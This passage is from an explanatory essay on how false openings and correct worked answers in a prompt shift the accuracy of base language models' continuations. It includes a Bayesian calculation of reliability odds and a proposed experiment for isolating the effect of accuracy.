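Larger models made fewer errors, but a false opening increased their errors more. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the prompt better and so imitate its accuracy or inaccuracy more closely. These figures come from text generated with some randomness. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the difference was again largest in the biggest model, at 7.1 points, but it didn't grow steadily with size.

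In one case, the largest model followed the false sentence about alcohol with the claim that eating too much red meat, sugar and fat can prevent cancer, evidently continuing the pattern of the mistake. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted errors. If a sentence wrongly places a building in Rome, a continuation about Rome will contain names that don't appear in the article about the building. The experiment also had no neutral opening, so it doesn't show whether true sentences helped or false ones hurt.

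Similarly, Korbak and colleagues note that models tend to continue poor code with more poor code, even when the user wants good code.

### Correct answers and the odds

Correct answers can be much stronger evidence than a claim, because an unreliable writer can't produce them merely by wanting to. In the tinnitus example, reliable documents answered a hard question correctly 95% of the time and unreliable ones 40% of the time. Each correct answer to a question of that kind multiplies the odds of reliability by 2.4. If the answers are independent, three of them multiply the odds by

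$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.40}\right)^3 \approx 13.4$$

In the invented corpus, this raises the probability of a reliable document from 63% to 96%. The claim that the author is an expert had lowered the probability to 36%, but adding the three answers to that prompt raises it to 88%. Repeating the claim three times would add very little, because a writer who makes it once can easily make it again.

But correct answers to easy questions, such as the capital of France, are almost no evidence that a document is reliable. If reliable documents get a question right 99% of the time and unreliable ones 97%, three correct answers raise the probability that the document is reliable only from 63% to 64%. That may be partly why a prompt with six correct trivia answers didn't help GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, though Lin's group had also used that prompt to pick many of the questions.

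The questions also have to be ones that the relevant kind of unreliable writer gets wrong. A page selling ear drops may describe the anatomy of the ear correctly, so correct anatomy in the prompt does little to rule out that kind of source. Correct statements about which treatments have failed in trials would do more, since the seller has a reason to leave them out. Jermyn's 132 proofs rely on the same principle.

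Solved examples also show a model the format of the answer, which may matter more than their accuracy. In the MeCo results, five solved examples added 9.1 points on CommonsenseQA, compared with 6.2 for Fact Monster's web address, but either could have helped mainly by signaling that the text was a quiz. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers could give a base model the same five hard questions with correct answers in one prompt and common misconceptions in another, keeping the layout and length the same. A third prompt could add "written by a leading expert" to the misconceptions. If the model made more mistakes with the third prompt than with the correct answers alone, the demonstration would have influenced it more than the claim.

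Users also have to know the correct answers before they can include them, and any errors they miss will end up in the prompt. For somebody asking about an unfamiliar illness, the easiest way to demonstrate accuracy may be to copy a few well-supported statements from a medical guideline, but they may find the answer to their question while looking for those statements.
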